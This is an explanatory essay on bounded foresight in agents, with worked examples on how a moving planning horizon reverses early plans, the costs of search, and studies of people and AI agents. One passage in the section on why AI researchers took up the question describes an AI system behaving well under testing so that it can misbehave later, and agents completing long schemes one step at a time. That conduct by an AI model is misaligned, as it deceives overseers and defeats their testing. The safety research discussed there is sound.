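# Bounded foresight in AI agents and the reversal of early commitments

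## Planning depth, early intentions and reversal

An agent has bounded foresight when it examines the consequences of its actions only a few steps ahead in a problem that lasts longer. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a household in an economic model, a chess program or a language model that operates software. An agent with bounded foresight can decide on a later action at the outset and then choose a different one when the time comes, because by then it sees more of what follows. Economists, cognitive scientists and AI researchers have each described parts of this effect, mostly in different terms.

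### A walk of three legs

A hiker in a car park has a complete and accurate map of the trails to the next village. Every route has three legs, and she has rated each leg by how much she would enjoy it.

| Route | First leg | Second leg | Third leg | First two legs | Whole walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake, shore path, main road | 3 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Lake, ridge path, gorge | 3 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 14 |
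| Wood, meadow, farm track | 5 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 10 |

This walk can be drawn as a decision tree, a diagram with a fork wherever she has a choice. A plan is one path through the tree, such as the lake and then the shore path. A policy is a rule that supplies an action for every fork, including forks she does not expect to reach. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) compares two ways of running language models that call outside tools, which differ in the same way. In the step-by-step arrangement, the model chooses each action based on the full record of the task so far and simulates only one step ahead. In the other, it writes out the whole sequence of actions before calling any tool, and can write a new one if a step fails. Only the second arrangement sets an intended fifth action at the start of a task.

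Planning depth, or horizon, is the number of future steps an agent considers before it acts. *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, a study of how people choose paths through a branching board, uses the same definition, so a participant with a depth of three considers only the next three moves.

The hiker plans only two legs ahead because tracing routes on a map is tedious. From the car park, she finds that the lake and the shore path are worth 9 together, the wood and the meadow 8, and the lake and the ridge 7. She sets off for the lake, intending to take the shore path from there. At the lake she traces two legs again, and this time the routes reach the village. The shore path ends in a trudge along the main road, for a total of 7. The ridge leads into the gorge, for a total of 11, so she takes the ridge instead.

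Her intention to walk along the shore was an early commitment, meaning a later action that the agent has already planned, whether or not anything binds it to do so. "Commitment" is weaker here than in ordinary speech, since she has promised nobody anything. Some such intentions are flimsy from the start. *Instrumentally Rational Myopic Planning*, an essay in the philosophy of action, describes a planner who forms intentions without judging whether his circumstances and motives will favour them when the time comes, so he collects intentions that he will plainly not carry out.

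Taking the ridge was a reversal, which means choosing an action other than the planned one when the only new information is what the moved window reveals. The map and her ratings had not changed, but her two-leg window had moved. It is a moving horizon, which keeps its length and shifts forward with every step. *Bounded Foresight Equilibrium in Large Dynamic Economies with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) comes closest to stating this in print. In its model economy, people add one more period to their planning each time a period passes, recalculate, and depart from their earlier decisions.

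The hiker reverses her intention only because she plans exactly two legs ahead and replans at the lake, so a short horizon alone is not enough. If she planned one leg ahead, she would head for the wood, because 5 beats 3, and would have no intention about the second leg to reverse. If she planned three legs ahead, she would intend to take the ridge from the start. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) models agents that search for a partial plan up to some budget, then follow it without further computation until it runs out or they meet a state the plan does not cover. Such an agent has bounded foresight, but it would have followed its plan along the shore.

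Looking further ahead does not always lead to a better result. If a castle worth 9 replaces the farm track at the end of the meadow, the best walk goes through the wood and totals 17. A hiker who looks one leg ahead finds this walk by luck, while one who looks two legs ahead goes to the lake, switches to the ridge and ends with 14. *Preference at First Sight* (2016), a formal treatment of short-sighted decision-making, makes the same observation and adds that a plan can be rational given what the agent can see and still differ from the one prescribed by classical decision theory.

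So far the hiker has ignored everything past her second leg, which few working planners do. The economist Michael Woodford (2020), in *Stablization Policy when Planning Horizons are Finite*, describes how the best Go programs choose each move. They search a finite number of steps ahead and estimate the chance of winning from every position where the search stops. They then work backwards from those estimates to value each available move, and play the one with the highest value. The estimate for a position where the search stops is a terminal value, which is the worth an agent assigns to everything beyond its planning depth.

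A good terminal value can prevent a reversal. Suppose the hiker has learned on other outings that high ground usually leads somewhere pleasant, and adds 3 points whenever her finger stops on a ridge. At the car park the lake and the ridge now score 10, against 9 for the shore, so she plans the walk she will actually take. But terminal values are rough because, as Woodford notes, it is practical to learn them only for a coarse description of the situation. A hiker whose experience comes from country where ridges end in scree would again plan on the shore path.

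Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, in the section *Agent Design Space*, sorts agents by planning horizon. A non-planning agent does not consider the future. A finite-horizon planner looks ahead a fixed number of stages, and a "greedy or myopic" agent looks ahead only one. An indefinite-horizon planner looks ahead a finite number of stages that is not set in advance, as when a robot plans a route to a room without knowing how many steps it will take. An infinite-horizon planner plans to keep going forever, like the module that keeps a legged robot upright. Different modules in one machine can have different planning horizons.

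A finite horizon in this classification need not be short. The textbook's example is a doctor who has time for one test and then a treatment, and who plans for both stages, so her planning depth matches the length of her problem. Bounded foresight means a planning depth shorter than the decision problem, so it depends on both the planner and the task. *Capability-Gated Planning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a planner has to complete a chain of construction steps before a final measurement. The planner succeeds only when the chain has fewer links than the planner has steps of look-ahead. More look-ahead helps with a given chain, but the planner fails again when the chain is made long enough.

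### Three meanings of myopia

"Myopia" is the usual word for all this, and it is a poor one, because writers also use it for two other things.

An agent with limited foresight ignores consequences beyond its planning horizon but gives full weight to those within it. *Policy Options at the Zero Lower Bound When Foresight is Limited* (Woodford and Xie, 2019) models households with this limitation. The government hands out money and later recovers it through taxes with the same present value. A household that merely discounted the future at the market rate would see that it was no richer, but the households in the model spend more because they ignore taxes beyond their horizon. The effect is weak because they spread the spending over time. Even when households do not look past the current quarter, a transfer as large as a full quarter's GDP raises output by only 0.3 per cent.

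Impatience, which economists call discounting, means foreseeing later outcomes but giving them less weight. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger imagine a button that gives an agent 1 point in the current episode, or run of the task, and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that maximises its reward and gives no weight to later episodes has reason to press the button even though it foresees the loss, although Xu and Hubinger also describe unusual kinds of reasoning that might stop it. They call such an agent "time-limited myopic". *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, a later post by safety researchers, uses nearly the same phrase for an agent that plans to a fixed horizon, and treats giving the future zero weight as a separate proposal.

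Myopic training rewards each action only for its near-term effects, but the resulting system may be neither short-sighted nor impatient. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind proposal for deliberately training agents this way, that language models learn by predicting the next fragment of text and still write coherent paragraphs. Xu and Hubinger distinguish myopic training from myopic cognition, which is internal decision-making that ignores distant effects, though they concede that it is unclear exactly what myopic cognition is. Conversely, a chess program may learn its terminal values from complete games but search only one move ahead during play.

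The three meanings are easiest to confuse in the extreme case. Farquhar and colleagues note that optimising only the next reward is equivalent to giving later rewards no weight and to having a horizon of one step.

### What does not count as a reversal

People and programs abandon plans for many reasons unrelated to how far ahead they look. One is impatience, in which a reward's appeal rises steeply as the reward gets closer. Distinguishing impatience from short foresight takes some formal analysis, but four other distinctions require only a careful look at the case.

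A change of plan is a reversal if the agent could have found the reason for it earlier, from information it already had. A hiker who turns to the ridge because a landslide has closed the shore path since her map was printed has learned a new fact, so her change is not a reversal. Suppose a chess program plans a knight move in answer to the reply it predicts. If the opponent plays that reply and the program moves a bishop instead, the change is a reversal, because a deeper search could have found the reason earlier. A different reply would have given the program new information. The economy in *Bounded Foresight Equilibrium in Large Dynamic Economies with Heterogeneous Agents* mixes the two cases, because in each new period agents see a further stretch of the future and also learn whether times are good or bad. Woodford's households compare their terminal values each period with what forward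 planning implies, and adjust them. That adjustment is learning, even in a period without outside news, so a change of plan that depends on it is not a pure reversal.

From outside, a reversal caused by limited foresight looks similar to a change of goals. At the lake the hiker will say that she wants to see the gorge, though an hour earlier she wanted the shore. But the gorge was worth 7 to her all along, and she would have given it the same rating in the car park. The distinction is harder to draw for agents that have no rating for an option until they examine it. If a person discovers that she likes the idea of a gorge only when she thinks about gorges, it is partly a matter of convention whether her goals changed or her view of them did. Anyone can check the goals of a program with a written reward function, but a trained network may have no such record to check.

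Forgetting differs from a moved planning window because it removes information instead of adding it. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* uses a version of the absent-minded driver problem in which an agent passes a series of identical decision points and cannot remember how many it has passed. If the agent meant to turn off at the third point but turns off at the second, it has done so without seeing any further along the road. Forgetting is harder to tell from reversal when a program discards its whole search after every move and starts again, because it has no record of any plan to depart from. The change is a reversal if the old window, applied again, would give back the old plan and the new window gives a different one, since the lost record then made no difference.

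The remaining possibility is random error, which models of human planning usually represent separately from depth. *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort* includes a lapse rate, the share of choices that a participant makes at random. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* adds noise to its model's evaluation of positions and drops some features at random before each search, to imitate lapses of attention. Cases are harder to classify when the error lies in the forecast and the later act is sound. *Noisy Foresight* (Chakraborty and Kendall, 2022) gave people a task in which they had to reason only about their own future actions, and still found substantial mistakes. A person who mispredicts her own next choice will depart from her plan without making an error at that moment, as the hiker does. Repeated runs help distinguish this pattern from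 random error, which a single run cannot do. If the hiker started again from the car park ten times, with no memory of earlier walks, she would plan to take the shore route and then take the ridge every time, whereas noise would make her choices vary.

### Why AI researchers took up the question

AI researchers came to this subject because they were worried about deception. A system that behaves well under testing in order to misbehave later gives up something now for a later gain, and Xu and Hubinger start from the idea that an agent that never makes such trades should have no reason to deceive. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* proposes myopia as a substitute for banning deception directly, because nobody knows how to define deception well enough to enforce a ban. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that acts indefinitely but plans only a fixed number of steps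 ahead. Such an agent never works on a new capability whose benefits would come later than that, which would make it easier to oversee. Some hoped that an agent that does not plan far ahead would not carry out long schemes. The walk gives one reason for caution. The hiker ended up in the gorge without having intended to when she set out, and an agent might similarly complete a long scheme one step at a time without having planned it.

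How far the hope is justified depends on whether, and under what conditions, later choices overturn early intentions, and on whether the models fit trained systems. The hiker and the Go program both lay out possible sequences of actions and compare the results. A standard language model has no dedicated component for this, though some researchers have added such a search to one. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) applies the framework to language-model agents anyway. It assumes that their effective look-ahead is often much shorter than their tasks, and derives a worst case in which the shortfall from the best possible result grows in proportion to the ratio of task length to look-ahead. The derivation covers any policy with a fixed look-ahead, but the premise that a language model behaves like such a policy needs separate evidence.

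## What looking ahead costs and how far it pays

The hiker stopped at two legs because tracing routes on a map is tedious, and the number of routes grows quickly with distance. If every junction offers b onward paths, a full search to depth d covers about b^d routes. With three paths at each junction, there are 9 routes of two legs, 27 of three and 59,049 of ten. A game program with 30 moves to choose from at every turn has 27,000 sequences to search at depth three and 810,000 at depth four, and it repeats that work after each move if it starts a fresh search. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes the perfectly rational agent of economic theory as one that foresees every consequence and can solve whatever optimisation problem follows. Any other agent has to weigh the benefit of looking another step ahead against the time and computation it takes.

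Suppose that looking d steps ahead improves an agent's expected result by 10(1 − 0.5^d), so each further step halves the gap between the improvement and 10. Suppose also that each step has three options and that tracing one route subtracts 0.1 from the result. Tracing all 3^d routes then subtracts 0.1·3^d. The last column shows the same calculation with 0.01 subtracted per route.

| Depth | Routes | Gain | Cost | Net | Net if search is ten times cheaper |
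|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5.00 | 0.30 | 4.70 | 4.97 |
| 2 | 9 | 7.50 | 0.90 | 6.60 | 7.41 |
| 3 | 27 | 8.75 | 2.70 | 6.05 | 8.48 |
| 4 | 81 | 9.38 | 8.10 | 1.28 | 8.57 |
| 5 | 243 | 9.69 | 24.30 | −14.61 | 7.26 |

Depth 2 is best at the higher price, because a third step would add 1.25 to the gain but 1.80 to the cost. At the lower price, the best depth is 4.

Reducing c, the cost of tracing one route, by a factor of ten adds only two steps to the best search depth. Going from depth d to d + 1 adds 5·0.5^d to the gain and 2c·3^d to the cost. The extra step is worthwhile as long as 6^d is smaller than 2.5/c, so c has to fall by a factor of six to justify each additional step. A thousandfold reduction in c raises the best depth from 2 to 6, and a millionfold reduction raises it to 10. Higher stakes also justify deeper search, and multiplying the gain by ten changes the best depth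 exactly as much as dividing c by ten.

Both curves are assumptions. The cost curve describes exhaustive search, and a planner that drops unpromising branches early needs less computation. Some theory supports the gain curve. *A Theory of Rolling Horizon Decision Making* (Sethi and Sorger, 1991) reviews earlier results on planners that use a moving horizon in an endless problem. In those results, when later costs count for less, the total cost of the planner's decisions approaches the lowest achievable cost geometrically as the horizon lengthens, which is the shape the gain curve assumes.

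But gains can also arrive all at once. In the construction task from *Capability-Gated Planning*, a planner that looked ahead fewer steps than the chain contained never succeeded. If the whole gain of 10 came at the third step, the net results at depths 1, 2 and 3 would be −0.3, −0.9 and 7.3. An agent that extends its search only when the next step improves the net result would never start.

### Buying forecasts

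Firms routinely schedule several periods of production, carry out the first period's decision and then plan again. *Rolling horizon procedures in nonhomogeneous Markov decision processes* (*Operations Research*, 1992) describes this practice in its abstract as by far the most common planning procedure in use. Most production-planning models before Sethi and Sorger's left out the cost of forecasting demand. Sethi and Sorger argue that firms plan with a moving horizon because forecasting costs money and forecasts are unreliable.

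In one model, a firm can pay an oracle to reveal future demand. At the start of each period, the firm decides how many future periods to buy forecasts for, and then how much to produce. It can buy the forecasts one at a time and stop whenever the next one isn't worth its price, so how far ahead it looks depends on what the earlier forecasts showed.

Their numerical example covers five periods. The firm can make 0, 1 or 3.5 units in each, and it pays for production, unsold stock and unfilled orders. Learning demand costs 0.01 for the current period, 0.02 for the next and 0.03 for the one after that. In the first period, the firm does best to start by learning current demand. If that demand is 3 units, the firm looks no further ahead and makes 3.5. If it is 1, the firm also learns demand for the second period, and if that is 2, for the third. The best first-period horizon is therefore one period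 with probability 0.6, two with probability 0.08 and three with probability 0.32.

In one continuation, the firm buys no forecast in the third period. Demand has just been 4 units, and high demand tends to persist in this example, so the firm can tell without one that it should produce as much as possible. By the fifth period it has unfilled orders for 1.5 units and still makes nothing, because Sethi and Sorger gave no value to the stock left at the end.

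Sethi and Sorger also prove that a limited horizon can be optimal however long the problem lasts. Suppose running the system costs at most ḡ per period, and each period's costs count α times as much as the previous period's, with α below 1. A firm that never buys a forecast then pays at most ḡ/(1 − α) in total, so no forecast can save more than that. If the price of forecasting one further period eventually stays above ḡ(1 + α)/(1 − α), the best horizon has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the problem. With α at 0.9, this threshold is 19 times ḡ. The proof relies on discounting as well as expensive forecasts, so it does not isolate the effect of costly foresight.

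The firm buys facts it did not have from the oracle, while the hiker only has to make the effort to read her map. Deciding when to stop involves similar arithmetic in both cases, but a firm that changes its schedule after buying a forecast is responding to new information, so the change is not a reversal.

### Inferring the cost from choices

Nobody can look up what it costs a person to think one step further, so the economist Theodoros Diasakos proposes inferring that cost from behaviour. *Complexity and Bounded Rationality in Individual Decision Problems* (Diasakos, 2009) models foresight as the depth to which a person searches a decision tree. The person sees the payoffs correctly within that depth. Beyond it, they know only the worst that could follow from each plan, and they form a belief about how much better than that they will do. Diasakos reissued the paper as a University of St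 Andrews discussion paper in 2013, and the university's record lists it as an unpublished working paper.

Diasakos gives an example in which the best plan is worth 11.25 but takes four steps of foresight to identify. An agent who looks one step ahead may settle for a branch worth 5. Diasakos treats the difference of 6.25 as the cost to her of looking three more steps ahead. Another agent takes the better branch but misjudges what to do later on it, which implies that looking four steps ahead instead of two would have cost her at most 3.75.

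The same reasoning applies to the table above. An observer who knows the gains and sees an agent stop at depth 2 can conclude that the second step cost at most 2.50, since the agent took it, and that the third would have cost at least 1.25, since the agent declined it. The observer can then find the exact cost of the third step by scaling up all the gains by a common factor. The agent will start to look three steps ahead when that factor passes 1.44, which puts the cost of the third step at 1.44 × 1.25 = 1.80.

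Raising the stakes also makes the model testable. Diasakos acknowledges that any reasonable choice fits some depth of foresight, given a suitable belief about what lies beyond the horizon, so a single decision cannot refute the model. But he predicts that, for every person and problem, some finite increase in the benefits of deeper search will produce deeper search. A person who never looked further, whatever the reward, would be a counterexample. The inference depends on the premise that every shortfall comes from the cost of search, because the model deliberately leaves out slips, misread payoffs and lapses of attention.

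### Deciding what to think about next

A single number is often too crude to describe how far a planner looks ahead. Someone planning a route may follow one promising path to the end and abandon another after a glance. Researchers in rational metareasoning, a field of AI that studies how to allocate computation, therefore treat planning as a series of small mental steps. Each step examines one future state and incurs a penalty for the computation it uses. The planner then either examines another state or stops and carries out the best plan found so far. The ideal planner maximises the expected value of that plan minus the total penalty, and these choices determine how far it looks along each path.

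On this account, how far ahead a planner should look depends on where the important consequences lie. If large gains and losses occur only at the first step, the planner has little reason to look further. If they occur only at the end of each path, it does best to follow paths to their ends or work backwards from them. The gap between the best plan so far and the next best also matters, because further search is unlikely to change the planner's choice when one plan is clearly ahead.

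Psychologists have tested these predictions with a task that shows what people examine as they plan. Participants planned a route through a small web of points with hidden values. They had to click on a point to see its value, and each click was followed by a three-second wait. They searched differently depending on where the large values lay, broadly as the ideal planner would. They also had a consistent bias towards examining nearby points first, even when a point further along would have been just as informative.

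### The regress objection

To find out that depth 2 is best, an agent has to know the gain at depths 3 and 4, and the obvious way to learn that is to look ahead that far. Choosing a depth is therefore another decision problem, which also takes effort to solve. The agent could decide how much effort to put into that problem, but this is a third decision, and so on without end.

The objection applies to all of these models. Diasakos describes choice as two stages, in which the agent finds the best plan for every possible depth and then selects the depth. An agent that literally did this would have searched the whole tree before deciding how much of it to search. Sethi and Sorger's firm has to work out the best response to every forecast it might buy. Even in their five-period example, they follow only one sequence of demands after the first period, because the cases multiply so quickly. The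 web in the clicking experiment has 17 points, but the problem of what to click next has over four billion possible states.

One reply is that the models describe behaviour, not the calculations behind it. Diasakos's model requires only that the agent act as if she had weighed how far to look ahead against the effort involved, and she might do that from habit. This is a fair defence of a model that economists use to interpret choices, but it doesn't help an engineer who has to give a program a procedure for deciding when to stop looking ahead.

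A more practical reply is that the agent need not solve the problem again each time. Sethi and Sorger show that when the environment has the same structure in every period and later costs count for less, a firm can do as well with one unchanging policy for buying forecasts as with any other. Someone can therefore compute that policy once for the firm to reuse. Designers can likewise set in advance how far ahead a program looks, and training or experience can adjust that distance. This saves work as long as new problems resemble the old ones.

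The regress also matters less when the alternatives are close in value. In the worked example, an agent that has narrowed the choice to depths 2 and 3 can lose at most 0.55 by picking the wrong one, so deciding between them is never worth more than that. A bad initial guess can lead to a much larger loss, since depth 5 is worse than depth 2 by more than 21.

Rules that take little computation can also end the regress. An early proposal in metareasoning was to choose the computation that would help most if the agent had to act immediately afterwards. An agent following this rule looks only one computation ahead, so the rule fails when two computations are useful only together.

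Iterative deepening avoids the need to choose a search depth in advance. The program searches to depth 1, then depth 2, and so on until time runs out, then uses the decision from the last search it completed. With three options per step, the two shallower searches add 12 routes to the 27 at depth 3. *Depth or Description* (Sengupta, 2026) tested the method on simulated agents that pay to ask questions before they commit to an answer. When search was limited to 4,096 units per decision, a three-step planner that fell back on a one-step decision whenever it reached the limit did worse than a two-step planner. When it fell back on the completed two-step decision instead, it never did worse than the two-step planner.

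None of these replies gives an agent the exact optimum without effort, but they make it plausible that agents look further ahead when doing so takes less effort or becomes more valuable.

### How far people look

The best evidence on human planning depth comes from *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023), in which van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues studied four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 possible unfinished positions. They fitted a search program to each player's moves. The program scores positions by counting patterns of pieces, extends the most promising line of play and drops poor branches. It also includes noise and random oversights, so it can make human-like mistakes. In games among 40 participants, it predicted 40.8 per cent of the moves it had not been fitted to. They measured planning depth as the length of the best line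 in the fitted program's search tree, counting both players' moves.

Thirty people then played five sessions against computer opponents. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, and their Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, rose by 90 points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. Depth also rose with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile version who had each played at least 100 games.

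Players in both groups became faster as they improved, so slower play does not explain the extra depth. Experts were also better at reconstructing the patterns that the program uses to score positions, and van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that recognizing these patterns better let them evaluate more positions per second. In the worked example, this corresponds to practice reducing the time needed to trace a route.

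They varied thinking time directly by giving 30 participants 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Estimated depth rose by about 0.04 moves for each additional second, so raising the limit from 5 to 20 seconds added about 0.6 of a move. This is consistent with the slow growth in the worked example, though three time limits are too few to establish the shape of the curve. People did not play better with the additional depth, possibly because they overlooked more patterns at the longest limit.

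The estimates of 4 to 6 moves are probably too high. They exceed what participants reported and what earlier studies found. The program often keeps searching after its decision has settled, while people stop more strategically. A version of the program that stops early gives lower estimates. Noise also accumulates along each line of moves, so the plan for the fourth or fifth move is much vaguer than the plan for the first. The increase in depth with practice is more reliable than the absolute number, since it held across a range of stopping thresholds.

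### Agents with a simulator to hand

An external tool can give software agents look-ahead. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine models that handle text and images the option to simulate an action before taking it. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake on a grid, navigating rooms, moving objects with a robot arm and solving Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. For these tasks the simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate.

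Average success fell for six of the nine models when the simulator was available, stayed the same for one and rose slightly for two. GPT-5 used the simulator in about a fifth of cases and went from 47 to 48 per cent, while Llama-4-Maverick used it in nearly every case and fell from 35 to 27 per cent. Some individual results improved, such as GPT-5's success on the frozen lake task, which rose from 77 to 89 per cent. When Qian and colleagues instructed the models to simulate before every action, performance dropped further. They also gave the models a video generator for answering questions about pictures, and GPT-5 never used it.

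The simple calculation implies that an accurate simulator that takes almost no resources to run will improve results. But it leaves out choosing what to simulate, interpreting the outcome and acting on it, and Qian and colleagues trace most of the failures to these steps. In the interactive tasks, models often kept replanning without making progress. Success was also lower when models called the simulator more often, though this may be because harder cases prompt more calls.

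In the published procedure, simulated steps count towards the same limit as real ones, so a model that simulated often had fewer turns left to act. The models tested are also an older generation, the strongest being GPT-5, and newer models may use the simulator at different rates. The experiment tests whether agents benefit from being offered a simulator, but it does not estimate how many steps ahead they plan without one.

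### When one step is enough

Sometimes an agent can avoid a deep search by measuring the right thing one step ahead. In one of Sengupta's tasks, one of several blocks of data contains the answer, and a context question reveals which block. The reply to that question gives no information about the answer itself, so the question gets zero on a one-step score that measures how much a reply reveals about the answer, even though it is the right question to ask first. A search several questions deep finds the question's value, but the work grows roughly as (n × m)^k for n questions with m possible replies each and a depth of k.

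Sengupta instead scores how much each reply reveals about the hidden cause of the data, which includes the context. In the noisy version of the task, a planner that combined this score with a stopping rule and one step of look-ahead did about a twelfth of the work of full three-step search. Its result was within 0.003 of the full search, on a scale where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, and the difference was within the margin of error. In a noiseless version with seven questions, choosing by the score alone gave 95.9 per cent accuracy, against 88.5 for three-step search, with about 1/6,600 of the work. Sengupta made that second comparison only after seeing the results.

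The score serves the same purpose as the hiker's 3 extra points for a ridge. It depends on a good description of the hidden cause, which somebody has to supply or learn. In a harder task, the answer is whether the relevant block contains an odd or even number of ones, so no single reply is informative until the rest are in. The score failed there when the fitted description was just the full list of data, because every question then looked about equally useful. Searching to the full depth beat stopping one step short by 0.442. When the description contained only the context, the relevant block and the answer, the score with its stopping rule matched full search with between a nineteenth and a fifth of the work.

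A poor description of the hidden cause can also ruin a working score. In the noisy task, Sengupta rewrote the hidden cause so that it also recorded the random noise in three of the questions. The new description fitted the observable data exactly as well as the old one and left the values from exact look-ahead unchanged. But the planners that relied on the score earned nothing in any of the 160 fitted models.

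## How a moving horizon overturns an early plan

The hiker's switch at the lake is one case of a general model. An agent with planning depth H considers every sequence of H actions it could take from where it stands. It scores each sequence by adding up the rewards along the way and the terminal value of the state at the end:

score = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H + W(x)

Here r₁ is the reward from the first action, r₂ the reward from the second, and so on; x is the state in which the sequence ends, and W(x) is the terminal value of that state. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from the new state with a window that ends one step later.

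The agent carries out the first action at once, so later planning cannot reverse it. The other H − 1 actions are early commitments. The agent reconsiders the second action once before carrying it out, the third twice, and the last H − 1 times, so it has more opportunities to reverse an intention about the distant future than one about the next step.

### The condition for a reversal

Suppose every action has one known result, so the agent learns nothing from its environment. After the first step, it compares the rest of its plan with other plans that began with the same action. Plans that began differently are no longer available, just as the hiker could no longer reach the wood after walking to the lake.

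The rewards inside the old window are the same as before, but the agent's estimate of each end state has changed. It used to rely on W(x), and now it can see one step past x. Call the change δ:

δ(x) = max [r + W(y)] − W(x)

where r is the reward for an action taken at x, y is the state that follows, and the maximum is over the actions available at x. Apart from the first reward, which both plans shared, each plan's new score is its old score plus its own δ. If the old plan led a rival by L points, the rival overtakes it exactly when

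δ(rival) − δ(old plan) > L

From the car park, the hiker scored the shore route at 9 points and the ridge route at 7, so the shore's lead, L, was 2. The third leg added 1 point to the shore route and 7 to the ridge route, for the gorge. She switched to the ridge because this difference of 6 was larger than the lead. If the gorge had been worth only 2.5 points, the difference would have been 1.5 and she would have kept to the shore.

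A new step that adds the same amount to every plan's value never causes a reversal, however large the amount. When another plan does score higher than the old one, the agent's next action changes only if the two plans begin with different actions. Otherwise the agent has changed only what it intends to do later, and it may change back when the window shifts again.

### Two ways to rule reversal out

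Reversals depend on errors in the terminal values. Suppose W(x) is exactly the best total reward the agent could collect from x onwards. That total is the reward for the best action at x plus the best total from the next state, so δ is zero everywhere and the best plan stays best as the horizon moves. If two plans tie, the agent may intend one and later follow the other, but it collects the same total either way.

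Approximate terminal values partly protect against reversals. If W(x) is never wrong by more than e points, a plan that scores more than 4e points above an alternative will not fall below it in any later window. The margin is 4e because the comparison uses four estimates, one for each plan before the shift and one for each after it, and in the worst case all four are wrong by e in the direction that favours a reversal.

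A fixed end date also prevents reversals. An agent that always plans up to step 10 looks ten steps ahead at first, then nine, then eight. No new step comes into view, so the agent could have included any better continuation in its original plan. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) gives its agents a fixed lifetime for this reason. It contrasts them with agents whose sliding horizon has a fixed size. Those agents are time-inconsistent, meaning that they plan one action and later take another. The paper attributes this to bad planning, since the agent wrongly predicts its own later actions.

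An agent with exact values for the states where its lookahead ends acts optimally even if it looks only one step ahead. If an agent instead plans to a fixed end date, it keeps to its plans, but they may be poor because it still ignores everything after that date.

### Prepare, then deliver or continue

A firm can skip a job and earn 1 elsewhere, or prepare for it and earn nothing at first. If it prepares, at the next step it can deliver the work for 3 and finish, or expand the job. Expanding earns nothing at first, then brings a bonus of 5 at step 2 and a penalty of 10 at step 3. The firm uses a terminal value of zero, so it ignores anything that happens after its window ends.

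| Depth | Plan at step 0 | Choice at step 1 | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skip | None | 1 |
| 2 | Prepare, then deliver | Continue | −5 |
| 3 | Prepare, then continue | Deliver | 3 |
| 4 | Prepare, then deliver | Deliver | 3 |

At depth 1, the firm compares a payoff of 1 for skipping with 0 for preparing, so it skips. At depth 2, it sees that it can prepare and then deliver for 3, so it prepares. At step 1, its window reaches the bonus, so continuing appears to be worth 5 and it abandons the delivery. It sees the penalty only at the next step, when it is too late to change that decision.

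At depth 3, the firm sees the bonus from the start and plans to continue. At step 1, it also sees the penalty. This reduces the value of continuing from 5 to −5, so the firm delivers instead. At depth 4, it sees everything from the start and has no reason to change its plan.

The reversal condition gives the same results. At depth 2, delivering led continuing by 3, and the new step added 5 to continuing and nothing to delivering. At depth 3, continuing led by 2, and the new step subtracted 10 from continuing. If the bonus had been 2 instead of 5, the depth-2 firm would have delivered as planned, because 2 is less than the lead of 3.

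Compared with keeping the original plan, reversing it loses the firm 8 points at depth 2 and saves it 8 points at depth 3. Both reversals are sensible given what the firm can see at step 1. The firm also does worse at depth 2 than at depth 1, where it never starts the job.

The effect of a reversal depends on what happens after the new window ends. Suppose a payment of 20 follows the penalty at step 4, so continuing is worth 15 overall. The firm at depth 2 still abandons its planned delivery for the bonus, but it ends with 15. At step 1, the firm at depth 3 still sees the penalty, so it delivers and gets 3. The firm at depth 4 initially plans to deliver, but at step 1 it sees the payment of 20 and continues, which also gives it 15.

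In the original problem, a fairly crude terminal value would lead the firm to deliver at step 1 when it plans at depth 2. It continues because it expects nothing after the bonus, but it would deliver if it valued that position below −2. The true value is −10, so an estimate that captured just over a fifth of the penalty would be enough.

### Waiting for ever

Sometimes each reversal leads to another. Suppose an agent can collect a prize once, and collecting it at time t pays t + 1. Waiting pays nothing. With a planning depth of 2, the agent at time 0 compares taking 1 now with taking 2 at time 1, so it waits and intends to collect at time 1. At time 1, it compares taking 2 now with taking 3 at time 2, so it waits again. The same thing happens at every later step, so the agent never collects the prize.

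Greater depth doesn't help. At depth 10, the agent first plans to collect 10 points at time 9, and one step later it plans to collect 11 at time 10. Each time the window moves forward, it adds an option worth exactly 1 point more than the old plan. An agent with a depth of 1 can only choose between 1 point and nothing, so it collects at once. An agent that always plans to time 50 waits until then and collects 51.

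The moving window only partly explains the endless delay, because this prize has no best collection date. Even an agent with unlimited foresight could always do better by collecting one step later. If the prize did reach a maximum, a moving-window agent that was still waiting would collect it then, since nothing in its window could be worth more. Endless delay in this problem therefore requires a prize that can always get larger.

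However, the reward need not grow without limit. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, considers an agent that can take an action b once for a reward of (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of the current step. The reward starts at 0 and approaches 1 without reaching it. An agent that looks two steps ahead always prefers to wait one step and then take b, so it waits forever. At step 100, it turns down a reward of 0.99 to wait for one that is about 0.0001 larger.

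A small penalty for waiting would end this delay. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, the agent would take b at step 10 and receive 0.9, because waiting another step would gain it only 1/110. In the first example, the penalty would have to exceed 1 point per step, since the prize grows by 1 point each step.

Hutter uses his example to show that a moving horizon can produce agents that "change their mind", though he notes that game programs often use one to keep their searches manageable. A long fixed lifetime has a different problem, because the best time to take b in a lifetime of m steps is step m. As m grows towards infinity, the agent puts off b for ever.

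### Choosing a horizon for an idealised agent

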